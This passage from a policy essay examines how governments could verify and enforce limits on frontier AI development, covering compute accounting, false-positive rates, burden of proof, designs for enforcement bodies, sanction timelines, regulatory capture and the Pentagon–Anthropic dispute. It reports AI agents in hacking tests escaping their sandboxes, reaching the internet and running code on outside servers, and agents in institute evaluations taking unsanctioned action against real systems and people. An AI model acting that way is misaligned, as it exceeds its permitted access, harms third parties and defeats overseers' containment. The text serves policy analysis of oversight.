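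Inspectors could start straight away by counting a data centre's chips and installing cameras, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes. They could then use what the paper calls compute accounting, in which the data centre documents its work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month, those chips supply 72 million chip-hours. If the developer can prove that 60 million went to serving customers, the other 12 million are enough for about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. That clears the developer of exceeding a limit of 10^26 operations, but not a limit of 10^25.

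Electricity records are less useful on their own. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, which no utility would overlook. But the chips may draw about as much power serving customers as they do training a model. A training run of 10^25 operations could also be done on 5,000 chips in 58 days, drawing only 7 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify training from power use alone, but easier if inspectors also had temporary access to the code, because they could learn how power use differs between kinds of work. They also suggest re-running a sample of the declared work to check that the records are true. Most of the technical methods they review would need years of research first, so the methods an authority could use now are inspections, documents and interviews.

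### Why a flag is not proof

Any automatic check of logs, chips or power use will miss some violations and flag some lawful runs. Suppose an authority checks 200 training runs, four of which break the rules. If its test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of lawful runs, it will flag, on average, about ten lawful runs and fewer than four violations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
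| 4 runs in violation | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 196 lawful runs | 9.8 | 186.2 |

The authority can expect about 4 true alarms and 10 false ones, so a flagged run has only a 27% chance of being a violation. The test is fairly accurate, but lawful runs outnumber violations by so much that a small error rate produces most of the flags. An authority that fined every flagged company would punish more than two innocent companies for each guilty one.

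A stricter test would flag fewer lawful runs but miss more violations. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of lawful runs but caught only 70% of violations, the authority would expect about 3 true alarms and 2 false ones, and would miss about one of the four violations. Investigating each flagged run with a second check is usually better. If that check is as accurate as the original test and its errors are independent, about 3.2 violations and 0.5 lawful runs will fail both, and the chance that a run failing both is a violation rises to 87%. The second check has to use different evidence, because two tests based on the same falsified log will make the same mistake.

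How often a flag is right also depends on how the authority chooses which runs to check. If it follows up tips and 20% of the runs it examines are violations, a single flag from the original test is right 82% of the time. Whistleblowers therefore make flags from technical checks more reliable, as well as providing evidence of their own.

A flag can still justify a short precautionary halt, but a fine or the loss of a licence should wait for the investigation.

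### How sure must an authority be?

How certain the authority must be depends on what it wants to do. In an American civil case, it can usually obtain a fine by showing that a violation was more likely than not. One flag, which implies a 27% probability of a violation, falls well short. Two independent flags would raise the probability above 50%, but courts are reluctant to find a company liable on statistics alone and would expect evidence about the particular run, such as a message or a witness. In EU competition cases, the Commission has to prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. The EU courts would probably apply the same standard to fines under the AI Act.

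Before ordering a company to stop its conduct while a case is pending, a court considers who is likely to win and compares the harm to each side. In California, if a public authority sues under a statute that expressly allows injunctions, such as the Unfair Competition Law, and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that waiting would harm the public more than stopping would harm the company. The company then has to rebut that presumption. To get a permanent injunction, the authority must first prove its case.

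A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law doesn't define this standard as a percentage, but American federal judges surveyed in the early 1980s put it at about 90% on average. The 87% from two flags would fall just short, even if a court accepted such figures. Many criminal offences also require proof of what the defendant knew, which a power meter can't provide.

### What if the developer had to prove that its model was safe?

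The law can change what the authority has to prove. American drug companies must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. If a company sells one without approval, the regulator has to prove only that it did so, not that the drug is dangerous. Similarly, a licence for frontier training would require the developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and the authority would need to prove only that training began without permission.

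Under Britain's workplace safety law of 1974, a prosecutor has to show that the employer exposed people to a risk, and the employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A court upheld this rule in 2002, partly because the employer knows best what precautions were available. AI developers would also know this better than a prosecutor. The United States has less freedom to shift the burden of proof, because its Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime, although a legislature can leave the defendant to prove some defences.

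It may be impossible to prove that a frontier model is safe. If Cotra is right that methods for measuring the risk of losing control are not settled, a strict authority would have to refuse every licence, and a lenient one would approve arguments it could not check. But a developer can prove narrower claims, such as that its test machines cannot reach the internet. Lawmakers could start by putting the burden of proof on developers for specific safeguards like this one.

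The lawyer's case for strict liability is also strongest for these safeguards. An authority would have to show only that a test machine was online, and could take an honest mistake like Anthropic's into account when setting the fine. Strict liability for building "superintelligence" would be much harsher, because a company could be punished without fault for crossing a line it could not reliably locate.

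## How should an enforcement body be built, and what must come first?

Few things in this field are easier to prove than that a test machine was online, but somebody still has to investigate, somebody has to decide on the sanction, and somebody needs the power to halt the test in the meantime. Proposals for an enforcement body differ mainly in who does these three jobs.

| Form | Example | Who investigates | Who decides on a sanction | Who can stop a project |
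|---|---|---|---|---|
| New department | Sanders–Casar bill | The department | The department, or a court for dissolution | The department, by refusing a charter |
| Office in an existing ministry | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A testing programme in the Department of Energy | The department or a court | The department, but only before release |
| Attorney general | California's suit against OpenAI | State lawyers | A judge | A judge |
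| EU body | AI Office | The AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission, mainly by restricting sales |
| Safety institute with legal powers | Proposal for Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute's scientists | The institute | The institute, if Parliament allows it |
| Private supervisor | Proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues | A team inside the company | The supervisor | The supervisor, for a few listed actions |

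The new department in the Sanders–Casar bill would be a cabinet-level agency, according to MeriTalk. That rank would help it in disputes with other departments, but a new department takes time to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and took its first enforcement action, against the bank Capital One, in July 2012. The EU also left two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would cover the time needed to build the department. Without the pause, developers would release several generations of models before the department could act.

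An office in an existing ministry can start sooner because it inherits lawyers, buildings and some staff. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within the Commerce Department, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the draft would give CAISI $300 million over three years and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would license private auditors to check developers. Industry critics say the audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation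 bill*.

The draft's audit requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If CAISI took as long as the consumer bureau did to bring its first enforcement action, it would have one year left to use its powers.

A ministry also has other goals, which shape what its office looks for. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that the government steered CAISI towards standards and innovation in 2025, with evaluations that concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. That list only partly covers agents that escape from a test for reasons of their own. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would instead put mandatory testing in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has supercomputers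 and staff cleared to handle secrets.

Enforcement by a state attorney general requires no new institution. An independent judge decides the case, which protects the company better than an agency ruling on its own accusations. But if California sued OpenAI, for example, a judge with no experience of AI training would have to write the rules for the company's tests. The judge could appoint an expert to monitor compliance, but only after California had won or settled.

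### A supervisor with a contract

All these forms need a statute or a lawsuit. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose supervision that could begin with a contract. Each developer would admit an independently funded team with the same access as employees and the authority to stop certain actions. A team member who saw a problem would take it to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The companies would pay into a common fund so that none paid its own supervisors.

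The supervisor could block any training run above an agreed amount of computation, the release of any model above an agreed level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

This has a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that did not pass. Statutory supervision came later. Contracts are also realistic because developers already sign them with evaluators, though those agreements give the evaluators no right to stop anything.

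However, the list of stops has no entry for resuming a test after a containment failure, and the contract would need one. When OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, it meant its agents to stay inside their sandboxes, so the restart was arguably not a decision to let agents operate outside one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing an expensive stop could also withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, and would let the stops take effect only once a set number of developers had signed. That would restrain companies that need outside money or rented chips, but would do little to restrain Google, which has plenty of its own money and chips.

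A private supervisor would also find it hard to punish anyone. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that penalises a company instead of compensating the other side for a loss. So the supervisor could ask a court to enforce an order to stop, but could not collect a deterrent fine.

The proposal is least developed at the highest level of escalation. Only the independent body could extend an emergency stop, but its term sheet gives it no power to stop anything. The term sheet describes five to seven people who judge companies' published answers about who holds control, and the body would not regulate companies or evaluate models. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in the idea, but they present the contract as a way to gain experience while legislatures write a law. The contract is useful for that purpose but too weak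 to be the final arrangement.

### What twenty jurisdictions have built

Many governments have set up bodies that can examine a model but cannot act on what they find. The best evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers places that matter in AI policy but host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya.

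Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and classified each provision by whom it binds and how strongly. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded this as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The final dataset covers 101 legal and policy documents and 144 public bodies.

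Only nine of the 144 bodies are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those nine have no enforcement powers. The five are the safety institutes of Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, so the figure is that high partly because the count of regulators includes some bodies that governments set up to do research.

Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, and the European AI Office is the only one that can act on what it finds. The others can publish a report or advise a minister. Two councils in the United Arab Emirates also have enforcement powers over AI, and a Kenyan bill would create an office with enforcement powers over AI too.

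The laws behind these bodies are equally limited. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing or verifying AI, six of them in binding law. Only two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, applied to the company that built the model. Under 90 of the 136, the party being examined could also be responsible for the test.

About four in five of the 144 bodies existed before they took on AI. Many are financial or data protection regulators, which can put pressure on the firms they already supervise without waiting for a new law. But they also keep their old reporting triggers, so there may be no duty to report an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment. The escape at OpenAI could have looked like such a failure in May.

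Schwab and colleagues chose the survey's jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions do not describe the world, and they left out the United States and China. They recorded the powers each body has on paper, not its staff or budget, which makes the AI Office, with its small evaluation unit, look stronger than it is. They may also understate the force of informal rules. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Still, the central finding is fairly secure, because it is easier to establish from a legal text that a body lacks a power than that it uses one.

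### Should a safety institute become the regulator?

The obvious remedy is to give the institutes legal powers, an idea Britain has debated the longest. Its AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants to make it an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards on frontier models.

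The main argument for having the institute enforce the rules is that few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and many of those in the British government already work there. A separate regulator would have to compete with the institute for these experts or rely on its advice. Giving the institute both jobs would also avoid a delay, because the scientists who found a fault could order the company to fix it.

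The main argument against giving the institute regulatory powers is that companies cooperate with it partly because it cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body that develops tests and supports outside assessments but does not regulate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports the worry that regulatory powers would hamper joint scientific work with developers, and adds that this worry grows if the Trump administration treats foreign regulation of American models as overreach. Companies could then stop giving a British regulator early access to their models, and Britain has no frontier AI law to compel them.

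A regulator that runs hazardous tests also needs somebody else to check its precautions. In ten evaluation runs, the institute recorded nineteen events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. Without an outside check, a regulator will be enforcing an isolation rule that it struggles to meet.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest keeping the institute as a source of expertise for a separate regulator, much as the National Cyber Security Centre advises the rest of the British government. This seems the better design, but copying the cyber centre exactly would recreate the problem. Under a 2023 agreement, the centre seeks a company's consent before sharing what the company has told it about a cyber incident with the data protection regulator. An AI institute with the same rule could know about a dangerous model while the regulator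 did not. The law should therefore require the institute to report serious safety faults to the regulator and let it keep ordinary research findings confidential. Companies would share somewhat less, but they would know in advance what the institute had to pass on.

The British government has not chosen either course. ControlAI argues that ministers have already promised to make the institute a statutory body, but a statutory body can still do only research. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the minister described its research and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). After the summer's break-ins, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, indicated that rules could become stricter if voluntary testing no longer protected the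 public (McCann, 2026, *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*). In September the government declined to support a bill banning superintelligence but said it was "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### Eight foundations, in order

Whatever form a government chooses, the body needs the same foundations. Each of the following depends on at least some of those before it.

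1. A clear legal duty. Investigators who find a badly isolated test cannot do much if no rule requires isolation. A vague duty is almost as bad, because the company and the authority will spend the case arguing about what it means.

2. Powers to obtain information. An authority without them sees what the company chooses to show. They should cover logs, internal messages and interviews with staff, with a penalty for false answers. They depend on the duty because a court will want to know which possible violation justifies the demand.

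3. Stable funding. Nobody sensible leaves a well-paid job at a developer for an office whose budget may lapse next year. If the money depends on a yearly political decision, the body may also lose its staff halfway through a long case.

4. Technical staff and secure testing facilities. Without the staff, the authority cannot tell a harmless network request from an escape, and has to accept the company's explanation. Without the facilities, it must either test a dangerous model on the company's machines or risk letting it out. The $300 million in the American draft comes to $100 million a year. At $2 an hour per chip, a cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $17.5 million of that. The rest would pay for 165 people at $500,000 each, including equipment and overheads.

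5. Published penalty guidelines. A company that cannot predict a fine cannot weigh it against the gain from breaking the rule, and every case becomes a new dispute about the amount. In EU competition cases, the Commission starts from up to 30% of the company's sales of the products involved, multiplied by the number of years the violation lasted. A hacking test has no sales, so AI guidelines would need another base. They could start from a multiple of the money the company saved, increase it for concealment and reduce it for prompt reporting.

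6. Separation of investigation from decision. People who have spent a year building a case are poor judges of whether it is any good. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives contested cases to a committee whose members took no part in the investigation. In the United States the Constitution forces some separation. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the securities regulator seeks to fine them for fraud. A 1977 decision had allowed the workplace safety regulator to fine employers without a jury, so the position of an AI safety agency would be open to argument.

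7. Prompt appeal to a court. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the courts did not finally throw the fine out until 2024. A wait of fifteen years is unfair to an innocent company and very convenient for a guilty one. An appeal also depends on a reasoned decision by somebody, or the court has nothing to review.

8. Emergency powers with a time limit. Without an emergency power, a dangerous test continues while officials write letters. Without a time limit, a temporary order can become a punishment that nobody had to justify. The power comes last because it relies on staff who can recognise an emergency and on a court that can quickly cancel a mistaken order.

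A government could begin before all eight are complete. It could start with a duty to isolate hacking tests and report any unauthorised internet access, a power to demand the logs, a small team on call day and night, and a 14-day stop order that a judge can cancel. Fines need the rest of the structure, because if a court overturned the authority's first large fine, every later threat would be less credible.

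Mehta's proposal, which draws on bank regulation, shows how such a team might prepare. It starts from the observation that discovering a risk does not by itself make anyone act. Developers, outside testers and researchers would send reports to a government coordinator, which would pass them to specialist groups for cyber, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have prewritten instructions for steps such as isolating a network or revoking access.

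To judge urgency, the coordinator would estimate how much damage a model could do:

effective compute at risk = C × A × R

Here C is the effective computation used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most extreme systems in the industry. Suppose a model is trained with 10^26 operations and has an autonomy of 0.9. If people believe it is securely sandboxed, they might set R at 0.01, for a score of 9 × 10^23. If the sandbox actually has an open connection and R should be 0.5, the correct score is fifty times higher. The score is therefore misleadingly low when people overestimate how well a model is isolated. Mehta deals with part of this problem by setting a minimum value of R for capable models and recalculating the score whenever a model's reach changes. All of this would begin as a voluntary pilot, because neither CAISI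 nor the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports can currently require companies to report AI incidents.

### From first alert to enforced sanction

Suppose all eight foundations exist and an alarm goes off at a developer because agents in a hacking test are reaching the internet. The law requires isolation and a report within 72 hours, as New York's law will for safety incidents. The developer reports on the last day allowed and later contests the fine.

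| Stage | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports the alarm | 3 | 3 |
| Authority assesses the report and orders a 14-day stop | 1 | 4 |
| Developer hands over logs and messages | 14 | 18 |
| Investigators study them, interview staff and repeat the test | 60 | 78 |
| Investigators write up their findings | 30 | 108 |
| Developer responds | 30 | 138 |
| A separate panel decides and sets the fine | 30 | 168 |
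| A court hears the appeal | 180 | 348 |
| Developer pays | 30 | 378 |

These are optimistic estimates for a well-staffed authority and a court that treats the case as urgent. The fine takes more than a year, but the test stops on day 4. If the authority had no emergency power, the test could continue until the panel's decision on day 168, or until day 348 if the appeal suspended that decision.

Under this timetable, the stop order expires on day 18, the day the logs are due, so a judge deciding whether to extend the order would have almost no evidence to review. The authority should demand the most important logs within a week and the rest later.

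If the clock had started with OpenAI's alarm of 27 June, the stop would have come on 1 July, ten days before the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. If it had started when agents first reached the internet, on 26 May, the stop would have come on 30 May. But the company took about two months to understand those first signs, and with a 60-day delay before the report, the stop would have come on 29 July, after the attack was over.

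So the first stage matters more than all the others for preventing harm. Halving the appeal time would save 90 days but prevent no harm, while a report triggered by internet access alone could have prevented the break-in. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that, for autonomous AI in general, supervision after the event no longer manages risk effectively and regulators have to take an active part earlier.

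### How long fines take under data protection law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, shows how far a real system can fall behind a timetable like this one. It has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. When a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU office leads the case. For many large technology companies, that is Ireland.

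The Irish authority opened an inquiry into LinkedIn in August 2018 and fined it €310 million more than six years later, in October 2024. Its inquiry into TikTok's data transfers to China took three years and eight months, from September 2021 to May 2025, and ended in a €530 million fine. Authorities in other member states can object to a draft decision, and a joint board settles the dispute if the authorities cannot agree. In 2025 the EU adopted a limit of 15 months for future cross-border investigations, with up to 12 more months for complex cases.

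Collecting the money takes longer still. By the end of 2025 the Irish authority had imposed about €4 billion in fines and, according to Irish press reports, collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Companies have appealed against most of the large fines, and under Irish law a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it.

Delay makes a fine smaller in practice. A company that can earn 10% a year on its money would need to set aside only about €560 million today to pay a €1 billion fine in six years. The Commission avoids most of this loss in competition cases by requiring companies that appeal to either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. An AI authority should have the same rule from the start.

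The comparison is too pessimistic in two ways. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, so it does not have to negotiate each decision with authorities in other countries. The 0.5% collection rate could also rise, because the companies may still have to pay if they lose their appeals.

In another way, it is too optimistic. A social network that broke the GDPR in 2018 was usually still running much the same service when the decision came, so the regulator could order changes to it. After six years, an AI developer would have retired the model, and perhaps the method of testing it.

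### How many inspectors, and who pays them?

American nuclear regulation gives a sense of the staff and money that close supervision requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees 94 power reactors at 54 plants and stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It had roughly 2,800 staff in 2024, or about 30 per reactor, though many of them deal with waste, medical materials and other matters. Congress requires the commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry. Owners pay an annual fee of more than $5 million per power reactor, plus hourly charges for work on their own cases.

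Frontier developers could easily afford a similar fee. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split the $100 million a year in the American draft equally, each would pay about $17 million, or about 0.13% of the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025. Because the fee would be compulsory, a developer could not withhold it over an unwelcome report.

Having many inspectors does not guarantee that they look in the right place. In 2012 about 110 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase, according to The New York Times, but none were in the investment office whose trades cost the bank about $6 billion that year. Inspectors at an AI developer would find it even harder to know where to look. A nuclear plant has one control room and changes little from year to year, so two people can get to know it well. By contrast, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents exchanging messages in a single set of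 tests. Resident inspectors would need software to search the logs and the right to investigate anything it flagged, anywhere in the company.

Recruitment would also be harder. The nuclear industry has long hired engineers trained by the navy, but an AI authority would have to hire from the companies it supervises, for much lower pay than they offer.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on licensing. In March 2008, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build and run two new reactors, and they received the licences in February 2012. A four-year wait is tolerable for a reactor that can run for sixty years. A May 2025 executive order required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, but even that is longer than many frontier models stay in use.

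An AI authority could avoid most of this delay by licensing the developer's facilities and procedures instead of each model. Inspectors would examine the test environment, the monitoring and the halt system once, and again whenever the developer changed them. The developer would only have to notify the authority before each large training run. A resident inspector who saw a fault could order a stop the same day.

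## Why might a regulator fail to use its powers, or misuse them?

An inspector who can halt a test the same day may never do so, because the government might lose more from the halt than it gains. Officials may also use the same power against a company that has defied them but broken no rule. The lenient prosecution of the aircraft maker Boeing is a recent American example of the first problem, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is one of the second.

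### Threats that are too costly to carry out

A commitment problem arises when a threat is useful before a violation but expensive to carry out afterwards. For a frontier developer, it would unfold like this:

1. The government announces that it will suspend the licence of any developer that breaks a certain rule. If the threat works, it costs nothing, because nobody breaks the rule.
2. A developer breaks the rule anyway.
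3. Suspension cannot undo the violation, and it would interrupt services that ministries, hospitals and the armed forces use.
4. If suspension would cost the government more than it brings, the government settles for something milder.
5. The developer can foresee steps 3 and 4 before it acts, so the threat doesn't deter it.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the same problem in 1977 with the example of a flood plain. A government that wants to keep people from building there can refuse to pay for dams. But once enough houses stand on the plain, it will build the dams, so people who expect this build there anyway.

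A government gains from punishing a developer mostly by preventing later violations. Punishment is worthwhile if the harm those violations would have done exceeds the sanction's cost to the state. Suppose a six-month suspension costs the state $6 billion in lost tax, delayed defence work and disruption, and would prevent five violations that would each do $1 billion of harm. The state would lose $1 billion by punishing, so it backs down. The number of violations prevented is likely to be small in this industry because an AI authority has only a handful of companies to deter, whereas a tax authority that prosecutes one evader can deter millions of people.

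K grows as the state depends more on the developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate companies they also rely on for their own operations and sometimes for tax revenue. They cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A long suspension could leave a company unable to honour such agreements, and the losses would spread to its suppliers and lenders. A developer can also raise K on purpose by winning defence contracts and customers who would find it hard to switch.

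Willingness to punish is one of the five conditions for a credible sanction. If its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and the other four stay at 0.8, the chance that a violator suffers the sanction falls from about 0.33 to 0.04. A harsher penalty may not help, because it usually harms the state more, which makes the state less willing to use it. If the owners of a $60 billion company see a 0.5% chance that the state would dissolve it, their expected loss is $300 million. A two-week stop that would cost them $500 million and has an 80% chance of being used is a stronger threat, because their expected loss is $400 million.

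Governments may punish a violation even when doing so has serious drawbacks, because public anger after a disaster can make punishment popular and some officials will apply the law regardless of the consequences. The commitment problem is therefore worst for violations that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a badly isolated test.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing is one of the two dominant makers of large passenger jets and one of the Pentagon's biggest suppliers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees check much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. By 2018 they were certifying 96% of Boeing's work, an FAA official told The New York Times. These employees depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, according to a House committee's report.

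The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing expanded the software's role late in the design, and two of its technical pilots concealed this from the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed. Pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS, and airlines avoided the expense of simulator training. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did.

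In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but signed a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing met conditions that included improving its compliance programme. The agreement did not require an independent monitor. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. This included a criminal fine of $243.6 million, which prosecutors calculated as the amount Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain removes the profit from a violation only if the company is certain to have to pay it.

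On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement expired, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, objecting to the role of diversity in choosing the monitor and to the court's limited say over the monitor's work.

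Prosecutors then gave up on a conviction. In May 2025, Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including the second fine, and to hire a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. Two months earlier, President Trump had chosen Boeing to build the next American fighter jet. There is no evidence that the contract influenced the prosecutors, who argued that the outcome of a trial was uncertain and that the agreement secured immediate benefits. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed for public safety, but that he lacked the authority to keep the prosecution going. Victims' families asked an appeals court to intervene. The only individual charged, a former Boeing technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

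The case suggests that a state will hesitate to convict a company it needs, even after 346 deaths and an alleged breach of the first settlement. But the FAA still grounded the MAX for 20 months, at an estimated cost to Boeing of $20 billion, about forty times the two criminal fines combined. After the panel blew out, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025.

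Both measures were temporary and tied to a specific danger, so officials could defend them without arguing that Boeing deserved to suffer. An AI authority could probably do the same if it paused a developer's hacking tests until the developer fixed their isolation, even if no government would dare to dissolve the company. Acting in time is harder. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after two crashes.

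### How regulators come to serve the industry

A regulator is captured when it drifts towards serving the firms it regulates, which can happen without bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry cares intensely about the rules that govern it, while each member of the public has only a small stake in them, so officials hear mostly from the industry.

A regulator may fail to use its powers because it depends on the companies it oversees for technical expertise. Officials who hear only a company's account of a risk may come to share the company's view of it. The FAA needed Boeing's engineers to explain Boeing's software, and an AI authority will need developers to explain their models.

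People also move between governments and companies. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to the French developer Mistral and held shares in it. In 2023 he campaigned against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and the French government took a similar position in the negotiations. France might well have protected a leading French company without him, so the case is better evidence that former officials have access to government than that they change its policy.

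Lobbying is easier to document. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. Weeks later, Time reported that OpenAI had privately pressed EU officials to soften the AI Act. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. New York later cut that law's maximum penalties.

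In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, and 15 of them named agenda-setting as a way for companies to influence it. The interviews recorded informed opinion and did not measure that influence. The prospect of a private job may not make regulators more lenient. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, led by the accounting researcher Ed deHaan, found that those who later took private jobs had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skills. This pattern did not hold for some of the lawyers who went on to defend companies against the commission.

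There is good evidence that developers shape AI laws, but little yet that they have captured an enforcement body, mainly because few such bodies exist. Developers also disagree with one another, which makes capture by the whole industry harder. A subtler danger for a licensing authority is that the largest developers would welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals could not afford them.

### Will states restrain a technology that benefits them?

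Some sceptics think that better institutions would not solve the problem, because governments do not want to restrain AI. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) accepts that states can regulate how people use AI but doubts that they can hold back its development. He argues that training leaves few outward signs and that states keep commitments only when compliance requires little sacrifice.

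Koonin's most distinctive argument is that the people who benefit from AI will be too numerous and vocal for any government to hold back development indefinitely. Few people benefit from nuclear weapons in everyday life, so a government that gives them up disappoints hardly anyone, whereas AI already helps doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers. The Trump administration's record gives his argument some support. Its executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing, and the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to impede American leadership.

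This argument is much stronger against a ban than against a safeguard. A developer can disconnect its hacking tests from the internet without depriving anyone of a cancer diagnosis. Governments also often restrain beneficial technologies. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months even though airlines and passengers wanted it to fly.

Koonin's claim about hidden training is also weaker for frontier models. His example is a model with 70 billion weights, trained on rented computers. Training it on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, by a standard rule of thumb of about six operations per weight per token. That is below even the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. However, this objection weakens each year as training becomes more efficient.

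Koonin concedes that domestic oversight can make developers more transparent and accountable. His remaining objection is that a country that restrains its own developers may fall behind its rivals. This objection concerns enforcement across borders.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Sanctions can also be too easy to impose. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from the military supply chain without accusing it of breaking any rule on AI development.

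The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance that AI made possible. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations.

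On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning the official negotiating the contract wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, "I think we are very close here."

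The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The second ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), came from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
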